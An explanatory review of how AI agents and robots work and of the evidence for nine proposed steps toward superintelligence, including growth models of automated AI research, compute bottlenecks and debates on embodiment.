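# From Today's AI Agents and Robots to Superintelligence: The Proposed Steps and the Evidence for Each

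## The agents, the goal and the nine proposed steps

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and receiving their results as it works towards a goal. Companies now offer agents that write software, search the web and, in some cases, control robots. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that would be more capable than large organizations of people across a very wide range of tasks. Researchers have proposed several routes from today's agents to superintelligence. These routes depend on different claims about computing power, AI doing AI research, and robots, and the evidence for one claim is often irrelevant to the others.

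### How an agent works

Most agents are built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text that, by itself, only produces text. Ordinary software called the scaffold, or "harness" at some companies, turns the model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

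*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how one such loop works. Codex is the coding agent of the AI company OpenAI. In Bolin's example, a user gives it the small job of adding an architecture diagram to the README, the file that introduces a software project.

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of tools, the agent's permissions, the current folder and, last, the user's request.
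2. The model generates a response, in this case a request to run a command that prints the README.
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the end of the prompt.
4. The model receives the longer prompt and generates its next response, which may be another command.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message to the user instead of a tool request. The message reports that the diagram is in place, and control returns to the user.

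Codex sends the whole history again with every request, so the prompt keeps growing. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Even before the window is full, the model retrieves particular facts less reliably as the text grows. Codex therefore replaces a long history with a shorter substitute.

Another remedy is for the agent to keep notes in a file outside the context window and read them back into the prompt later. Anthropic gives the example of its model Claude playing a Pokémon game over thousands of steps. In one note, Claude recorded that it had spent 1,234 steps training on a single route and that its Pikachu had gained eight levels towards a target of ten. After its context was reset, the agent read its notes and continued from there. The numbers inside the model that were set when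 it was trained stay fixed however long the agent runs, so whatever it picks up along the way exists only as text.

### The same loop in a robot

A robot agent adds embodiment, meaning a physical or simulated body through which a system senses and acts on surroundings that respond. Robots from the AI company Google DeepMind use two models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planning model that observes the room, works out the steps, passes each one to a second model and tracks progress until the task is complete. The second model is a vision-language-action model, which converts camera images and an instruction into motor commands.

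The robot's loop closely resembles the coding loop. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers declare the robot's controls as tools, much as Codex declares its command line. In the demonstration, Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, fetches a popcorn snack. The planning model calls Spot's navigation and arm controls and gets video back instead of printed output.

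The difficult part for a robot's planner is judging whether an action worked. A command usually returns text that shows this, but the planner has to infer it from images. Hansen and Xu tested this by dividing tasks into five stages of progress and having the planning model assign video frames to those stages. The model was right 57.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing. It did better at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of just under a second.

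Robots need notes too, because two moments in a long task can look the same on camera. According to *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a model with little record of its history can skip stages, repeat completed actions or carry on after a failure it did not observe. *RDGen* (2026) guards against these errors with a verifier, an automatic check of whether a system's output is right. A planner picks the next action, a control program carries it out and the verifier examines the new image. The memory records the action as complete only after the verifier confirms success.

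*Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests how much a planning layer adds by comparing a robot model working alone with a planner that uses robot models as tools. On a long task with a real robot arm, the planner version succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts and the model alone in 5 of 20, too few attempts to rule out luck. The planner version also made modest gains of about 4 and 6 percentage points on two simulated benchmarks.

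### What these systems can do in December 2026

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, collects recent results from costly AI runs. AI systems translated Bun, a 500,000-line codebase, into another programming language in under two weeks. They found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them. They also produced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns quantum speed-ups, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The report lists continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning as clear weaknesses of today's models.

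Robots are well behind AI agents. The tasks Parada describes last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. A humanoid robot can walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf, and a five-fingered hand can tie knots and seal a ziplock bag. Engineers can adapt the smallest model to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Parada concedes that the robots still move slowly, and the tasks are demonstrations without success rates. In November 2026, in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced a successor with better dexterity, reliability and safety.

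### What counts as superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues use the median person as the standard. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already outperform people at many things.

Definitions of superintelligence have moved from comparing a machine with a person to comparing it with an organization. The statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, and from this Good derived the idea of an intelligence explosion.

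The philosopher Nick Bostrom also compared superintelligence with individual humans. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost all areas, among them social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. This definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom does not count them as intellects, and they do worse than a single brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

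Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar for superintelligence. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence to solve the problem, and no machine could reliably outperform them.

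The three definitions can differ on whether a large group of AI systems, each no cleverer than a person, counts as superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues would count the group if it outperformed the experts. Bostrom's definition allows for a network of computers, but only if the network amounts to an intellect. Good (1962) had already written that when machines communicate very closely, whether they count as one machine or as several is "a matter of definition".

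Behind the newest definition is a formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score. For an agent π it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every task environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, so simpler environments carry more weight. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, so its use is conceptual. It places intelligence on a continuum where the human level has no special place.

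### Four routes beyond human level

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) gives the same four and describes the literature as converging on them.

The scaling route continues what developers already do, with more computing power, larger models and more data. Scaling is usually measured by effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, because each year hardware improves 1.5-fold, spending grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Scaling is the only route with a historical record to extrapolate from, but it is unclear how much capability each further increase in compute will add.

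A paradigm shift would replace the present way of building AI. One candidate is a system built around an explicit world model, a learned model that predicts what happens next given a situation and an action. Another is hardware that imitates neurons. Genewein and colleagues consider such shifts nearly impossible to predict.

On the third route, many agents form a collective that works like a company or a market. Digital workers can exchange information far faster than people can, so an AI chief executive could talk directly to every employee and do without most layers of management. But human groups benefit from their members' different skills as well as from their numbers. It is not yet known whether copies of one model can benefit in the same way.

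The fourth route is recursive self-improvement, in which each better AI system speeds up work on the next. Most obviously, AI can improve code and chip designs. It can also produce data, such as proofs and software tools, for later systems to learn from. Groups of agents can specialize, save resources and use what they save to add more agents. There is no earlier case on which to base a forecast, and Genewein and colleagues allow for anything from explosive growth to an early halt.

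The four routes can run in parallel and reinforce one another, but they all begin at AGI and so don't cover how today's agents would get there. The authors see fairly broad agreement that the current approach won't be enough to reach AGI without additions such as continual learning.

They also say in a footnote that forecasts about general robotics are outside their scope. This omission matters because their own argument repeatedly involves physical limits. Laboratory experiments and chip manufacturing take time that faster thinking cannot remove, and this would slow self-improvement. Any complete account therefore needs claims about robots and factories from other sources.

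### The nine steps

With robotics added, the routes break down into nine separate claims.

1. More compute lets agents do longer and harder tasks. Researchers track this with the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an agent completes with a stated success rate.
2. Agents keep learning from experience after training. Notes in a file are a weak form of this. The claim concerns skill that lasts and accumulates, whether in the model's own numbers or in what it stores elsewhere.
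3. Agents improve their own code or training. An agent might rewrite its scaffold, or a model might generate better training data for its successor.
4. Agents speed up AI research. Here AI works as research staff, possibly under human direction. Writing code is part of the job, and so is research taste: skill in choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust.
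5. The speed-up feeds itself. Each improvement has to bring the next one sooner, and by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research.
6. Robot skill grows with data and carries over to new bodies and places. This is the hope behind robot foundation models, which developers train on many robots, tasks or recordings of human movement and then adapt to particular machines.
7. Physical or simulated experience makes a system more intelligent in general. A robot that becomes better at folding laundry supports step 6 only. Step 7 calls for gains on problems that have nothing to do with the body.
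8. Teams of agents achieve what single agents cannot. The fair comparison gives the single agent as much computing power as the team.
9. Machines enlarge their own physical base of chips, power and robots.

Steps 3, 4 and 5 are easy to confuse. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguished them in October 2025, in a passage that appears in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*. He wrote that the field had not yet reached self-improving AI but already had "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", which describes steps 3 and 4. Step 5 could still be false if AI made researchers twice as productive but each new advance took more than twice the work.

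The table shows what each route requires to go beyond AGI. Learning through a body has its own row, although it is one version of a paradigm shift.

| Route | Steps it needs | Steps that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 1 | 9, if people cannot build chip factories and power plants fast enough |
| Paradigm shift | 2 or 7, if the new method relies on experience; otherwise none in particular | 4, if AI does the searching |
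| Learning through a body | 7, and also 6 if the body is physical | 2 |
| Collectives | 8 | 1 and 2, through more capable members |
| Recursive self-improvement | 5, together with 3 or 4 | 9, once chips or power run short |

No route needs all nine steps. The most demanding is probably the version of recursive self-improvement in which machines also build the factories and power plants, which needs at most five (steps 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9). A failure in robotics would block that version but not the collective route. If step 5 failed, runaway self-improvement would be ruled out, though ordinary scaling could continue.

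### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory shows what follows from stated assumptions and what the limits are. AIXI, the formal agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, is an upper bound for every real system, but no computer can run it. Measured trends show the direction and speed of change, and they support forecasts while their causes persist. The scaling laws that link compute to performance have predicted well in some settings and failed in others. Controlled experiments are best at identifying causes, because ideally only one thing differs between the groups, but their results may not carry over to other tasks or newer models. Observation of companies and working robots captures real conditions, but many things change at once, and companies choose what to publish. A case report, such as the conversion of Bun, shows that something is possible, but it can't give a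 success rate unless someone has also counted the failed attempts.

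## Growth models of self-improving AI

Step 5 holds only if better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of the work slows it down. Economists have modeled these two effects with simple equations, and most of the disagreement is about the numbers that go into them.

### Good's argument as an equation

Good reasoned that because an ultraintelligent machine would outdo people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, it could design even better machines. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

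Good's premises don't establish that there will be an intelligence explosion, because they leave open how long each new design takes and how much better it is. If every machine took twice as long to design as the one before, improvement would continue forever without an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Good's conclusion can fail if ideas become harder to find or if the self-improvement loop runs short of some other input.

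To fill the gap, economists have borrowed a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a fixed stock of chips, and let L be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because people who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress about 52% faster. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder. With β = 0.5, the same effort produces growth about 29% slower each time A doubles.

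As long as people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, L rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as good can do twice as much research on the same chips. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if r = λ/β is greater than 1 and slows if r is less than 1.

Suppose λ is 0.6. If β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling of A takes about 7% less time than the last. If β is 0.7, r is about 0.86 and each doubling takes about 7% more time than the last. These changes compound over successive doublings. The table shows the months needed in each case if the first doubling takes three months.

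| Total improvement in software | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | 22 | 30 | 42 |
| 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | 34 | 60 | 125 |
| 40 doublings (about a trillionfold) | 42 | 120 | 627 |

With r = 1.2, the total time never passes 45 months, however many doublings there are, because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. In the model, A becomes infinite at 45 months, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

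No real system would get there. By the fortieth doubling, the equation allows only about six days for each further one, while training a new model can take months. Software also has a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, observe that no program will ever make a basic calculator perform as well as a top expert. In their model, r falls by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the ceiling, and progress slows from then on.

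### Estimates of r

Research has become harder in most fields that economists have studied. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Bloom and others (2020) on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort. AI developers have also used up some easy gains. Removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from are improvements they can make only once. This evidence doesn't settle whether r exceeds 1, because it can do so even when β is well above zero.

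Nobody observes λ and β directly, but researchers can work out their ratio, r = λ/β, from history. If software improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have just offset the extra difficulty. λ times the growth rate of L then equals β times the growth rate of A, so r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L. This means software doubles r times each time cumulative research effort doubles.

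In the 2025 Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this method to several areas of machine learning and computer science, using the number of researchers as a measure of effort. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the history of chess programs, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) applied it to language models and computer vision. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) collected the figures from these studies and added a new one, based mainly on how much the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science has fallen.

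| Study | Data | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | not given | 1 to 4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
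| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The margin is narrow in Tadepalli's estimate, because efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading AI companies grew almost as fast, about 2.4-fold.

Davidson and Houlden's figure depends heavily on judgement. They start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision by the research group Epoch AI. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also yields more capable models, and raise it to 4 to account for improvements that developers make after the main training. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get bigger machines for which to invent new algorithms, and to 1.2 because returns would worsen over time. Without the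 initial doubling, the same deductions would bring the estimate well below 1.

All these data come from years when people did nearly all the research. Using them to forecast how fast an automated laboratory would advance assumes that AI effort contributes to progress in the same way as human effort.

### Other feedback loops

The equation holds the number of chips fixed and leaves out the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both. In its model, research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation calibrated to recent AI trends, with AI doing all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors,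 the model reached a singularity within six years.

Progress could still accelerate even if r is below 1 for software alone. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for the production of more chips. These odds are judgements, and the two loops with better odds are slower because they need factories and perhaps robots to build them. Trammell and Korinek's review of the economics of full automation likewise finds that growth would rise dramatically if machines could make more machines, but that automating research alone might not be enough.

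### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Automation would multiply the thinking done in research, but the supply of chips for experiments would stay fixed in the short run. How much this would speed up research depends on whether thinking and experiments are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as when careful design lets a researcher run fewer experiments. They are complements if a shortage of one limits the benefit of adding more of the other. For example, a taxi firm with ten cars gains little from hiring its hundredth driver.

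Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out the conditions for an explosion in each case, which are given below in the notation used here.

- If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, which is the earlier condition that r exceeds 1.
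- If σ equals 1, λ must exceed β even after a reduction for the weight of computing power in research.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so research would have to get easier as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, because it would mean that human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. So if thinking and experiments are complements, a high estimate of r is not enough to imply an explosion.

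The study estimated σ from how four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) combined staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose over that period while computing became much cheaper. If companies respond to such a change by shifting strongly towards computing, the two inputs are probably substitutes. This method gave an estimate of 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. As the largest models grow, an experiment near the frontier requires more computation, so cheaper chips don't necessarily allow more experiments. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

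The data cannot show which of the two answers is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one third of the computing used for training. The exact fraction would not matter if it had stayed constant. But if it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and the one based on experiments could be badly wrong, because the assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance. Davidson and Houlden avoid the dispute by setting σ to exactly 1. Their r of 1.2 allows for scarce computing power, but not for the possibility that scarcity stops the loop altogether.

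Computing power for training is another possible constraint. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Hans Gundlach and others (2025) that recent algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, about 2.5-fold a year compared with 1.5-fold. In the extreme case, better algorithms would help only on larger computers, and a laboratory that stopped adding chips would soon stop advancing. A more hopeful reading is that researchers may have developed algorithms for large computers because they expected to have them, and would otherwise have found different ones.

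Each new generation of AI might also take months to train. Eth and Davidson accept that this would slow the self-improvement loop, but argue that more efficient training would also shorten the runs.

### Work that AI cannot speed up

The simple equation also assumes that AI can do every part of the research. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much depends on this. If a share s of the work stays at its old speed and the rest becomes k times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

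1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose a quarter of AI research stays at human speed. If AI makes the other three quarters ten times faster, the total speed-up is about 3.1 times. If it makes them a hundred times faster, the total is about 3.9 times. Even if those three quarters took no time, the research would still take a quarter of its original time, so the total speed-up can never exceed four times.

Amdahl's law assumes that every task is indispensable. In practice, a researcher short of good ideas may be able to run more experiments instead, so plenty of automated work can partly make up for scarce human work. Tadepalli's model allows for this and includes Amdahl's law as its strictest case. With the elasticity of substitution between research tasks (σ) set to 0.61, a mid-range value from models of automation and growth, leaving the same quarter of the work to humans would cap research output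 at about 35 times its original level.

A cap of this kind rises as AI takes over more tasks, so its effect over time depends on how fast the human share shrinks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model if automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli splits this requirement in two. Capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, has to grow fast enough that the remaining human work does not hold back overall progress. Efficiency, the amount of research that AI gets out of each chip, also has to grow, because otherwise automating more tasks only spreads the fixed stock of chips more thinly. Separating the two removes an odd implication of the simple equation, that enough first-year students could replace any leading researcher.

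Tadepalli estimated a return, comparable to r, for each condition, and both returns have to exceed 1. The estimates were 3.45 for capability, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, as shown in the table above. Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs were chosen to span the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the draws, which is a more robust result.

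Uneven progress could also produce only a temporary burst. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a low-level routine that already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, so AI can at most double its efficiency. If AI is good at optimizing such routines but poor at inventing new architectures, research will speed up for a while, until the parts that AI has not improved limit it.

### Thorstad's case against sustained explosive growth

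In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that explosive growth over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. He would normally expect fast growth to slow down, because ideas become harder to find, production runs into bottlenecks, and physics limits what machines can do. Genewein and colleagues largely agree. They call sustained hyperbolic growth, the kind that leads to a singularity, a strong assumption, and they expect friction to slow growth into an S-curve long before the curve becomes vertical.

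The objection that ideas get harder to find does not show that r is below 1, because growth models already include that difficulty as β. Growth also need not last long to matter. Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling on software 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that could fully automate AI research. They reason partly that a human brain learns over a lifetime with about 10^24 operations, while they suppose that training such an AI would take about 10^28. That difference alone leaves room for a ten-thousandfold gain in efficiency. The rest of the range is largely guesswork about how far a machine could improve on human learning.

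On these assumptions, they estimate about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that ten years would. Fitting thirty years of progress into one would require a major paradigm shift or implausibly large gains in efficiency. Their scenario begins with AI that can replace each researcher with 30 copies thinking 30 times as fast, and it includes no pauses for people to check the work.

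Much of the 60% comes from the starting jump. Davidson and Houlden assume, at the median, that full automation would immediately make software progress eight times faster. Software accounts for half of recent AI progress in their model, so this jump alone would fit about four years of progress into one, even if r were exactly 1 and progress did not accelerate afterwards. That would be a very large version of step 4, with no contribution from step 5.

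Thorstad's argument is convincing against a literal singularity and against growth that stays explosive for dozens of orders of magnitude. It is much weaker against a short burst of rapid growth, which needs r to stay near or above 1 for only a few orders of magnitude.

### A loop without a self-rewriting agent

In the equations, L stands for the research effort of a whole laboratory or industry, whether it comes from one agent, a thousand specialized tools, or people assisted by both. The equations don't require a machine that designs better machines, as Good imagined, or a single agent that rewrites its own code, as later writers often pictured.

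*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) developed this point into an alternative account of how AI might advance. AI research consists of tasks, such as proposing designs, writing code and testing the results. As AI systems take over more of these tasks, they speed up the development of better systems, which take over more tasks in turn. The improvement comes from distributed research and development, and no individual system has to modify itself. Drexler adds that agents able to rewrite themselves would lose their practical value as they became easier to build, since ordinary automated development would already be improving AI.

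If Drexler is right, step 4 is enough to support step 5, and a failure to build agents that successfully rewrite themselves would be weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. Drexler also argues that people could guide and monitor the process from outside the central research loop without slowing it. This is more doubtful if people still have to make some of the important decisions inside the loop, such as which experiments to trust.

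### The missing measurements

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close current AI is to the threshold. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and assumed a return to research, which corresponds to r, of 1. On these figures, the loop sustains itself if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

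The actual figure seems to be lower. Engineers at Anthropic reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive, after Claude had gained 16 points. That is about 9% per point, and the survey answers probably overstate the gain. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have raised productivity more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to rise and do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

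Faster progress inside a company such as Anthropic would not settle the question either, because its computing power and staff are also growing, and Step 5 is about what would happen if they stopped growing.

Tadepalli calculates that knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, more than all the other inputs together. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten. AI companies could narrow this range, since they know how much computing power their recent models took to train and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track such figures, along with how researchers spend their time, and report the sensitive ones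 to governments in confidence.

An experiment is needed to measure how much limited computing power would slow AI research. A company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI workers in place of the extra staff. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

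## Does general intelligence need a body or its own experience?

Growth models of AI research rest on the assumption that better software can keep making AI more capable. But some researchers expect systems that learn mainly from text to stall before reaching superintelligence unless they also learn through a body, or at least through their own actions.

Discussions of embodiment often run together three claims:

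- A body is necessary for general intelligence. A single generally intelligent system without a body would disprove this.
- Experience of acting is necessary, with or without a body. A coding agent has such experience when it runs a program, reads the error message and tries again.
- A body or experience of acting helps, though a system could do without either. Step 7 requires no more than this, and testing it takes a comparison between systems that are otherwise alike.

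*Intelligence Across Embodiments* (Ai, Christensen and Su, 2026) draws a related distinction between data generated by other agents, often humans, and data a system generates through its own interactions. Language models first learn from human text. Many then improve at skills such as programming through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward.

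### Arguments from evolution and meaning

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer play checkers well than to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years but had produced abstract thought only recently. *SIMA 2* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on an agent that plays video games, similarly notes that summarizing law has proved easier for AI than clearing a dinner table.

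Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that if perception and movement took most of evolution's time, they must be the hard part, and reasoning should be fairly simple to add once they work. He therefore built simple robots that reacted directly to their surroundings and had no central model of the world.

AI has since developed in the opposite order. Language models do expert work in several fields while robots still move slowly. Moravec's paradox is good evidence that physical skill is hard to build, but it doesn't show that abstract reasoning depends on physical skill.

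A different argument concerns meaning. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, since every definition would lead only to more unknown symbols. He called this the symbol grounding problem and proposed that some basic symbols must be tied to things the system can perceive.

Current models are less closed off than Harnad's dictionary reader, because many learn from images, sound and video as well as text, and agents get responses from programs and proof checkers. It's unclear whether a lack of grounding would limit what a system can do. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) traces related criticism from the philosopher John Searle to Alexander Lerchner's "abstraction fallacy", the mistake of treating an abstract description of a physical process as the process itself. It concludes that consciousness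 depends on living, metabolic processes rather than computation. Even if that is right, an unconscious system could still be superintelligent.

### World models and the Era of Experience

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice because the teenager already has a model of how the world works. Someone with such a world model can predict that a car will leave the road if it takes a sharp bend too fast, without having to try it. He proposed training machines to predict how a scene will develop in abstract terms, leaving out details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf. A system could then test actions in its model before taking them.

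This argument mainly supports learning from video. LeCun himself says infants pick up most of their basic knowledge of the world by watching, with little interaction. If so, a machine could learn much of the same from recordings, without having a body or acting in the world.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, makes the case for acting. Silver led the development of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. They argue that human data is running out in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that imitating people cannot carry a system far beyond what people know. They want four changes:

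- Agents should learn from one long stream of experience, instead of from separate short conversations.
- They should act on the world through digital or physical controls as well as through dialogue.
- Their rewards should come from measured results, such as a student's exam marks or a patient's heart rate, and less from human opinions of their answers.
- They should plan in ways they have learned from experience, which need not resemble human reasoning.

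Their leading example, DeepMind's AlphaProof, has no body. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

Both men have founded companies on these ideas. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver's company is worth $5 billion and aims to reach superintelligence with the methods behind game-playing AI. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed. On Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

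Sutton and Javed also hold a "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. This makes the methods that worked in games harder to apply elsewhere. AlphaGo could practise in a perfect simulator because the rules of Go fully specify the game, but nobody has such a simulator for medicine or business.

### The abstraction barrier

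Genewein and colleagues list a related obstacle, the abstraction barrier, among the possible bottlenecks on the way to superintelligence. They credit the hypothesis to their coauthor Lerchner. Today's models learn mainly from material made by people, who have already sorted the world into concepts such as force and cause. Models are excellent at absorbing and recombining these concepts, but if they cannot form new ones from raw data, they may surpass people only in speed and memory.

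Genewein and colleagues support this with a thought experiment in which developers train a modern model on the usual amount of text, but the text contains only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to reach general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar test, in which an AI would have to find general relativity from what Einstein knew in the early 1900s.

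If a system must form its own concepts, it must also check them against reality, so slow laboratory work would delay new ideas as well as new hardware. Genewein and colleagues call this the embodied bottleneck. No simulation is precise enough to replace long experiments on new organisms or the weather. They suggest getting around the abstraction barrier either by the collective route or by switching to systems that learn by interacting with the world.

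The thought experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a body or of experience. People had both for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone invented calculus, and no individual with only pre-Newtonian texts would have reached general relativity either. Among other things, they lacked instruments, measurements and generations of earlier work. An AI system could obtain measurements from a laboratory without having learned through a body. Researchers could run smaller versions of the test by training a model only on text from before a known discovery, although far less text survives from earlier centuries than a modern model needs.

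The best evidence against the claim that general intelligence needs a body comes from recent mathematics. Models without bodies, trained mostly on text and code, have proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and shown that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with an added external force, can become infinite in finite time. Mathematics is only one field, but people have long considered it a high point of human intelligence.

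We can learn much less from these proofs about whether experience of acting is necessary, because the models that produced such results have usually had some. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often consist of reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, now use at least as much computing power as learning from general text.

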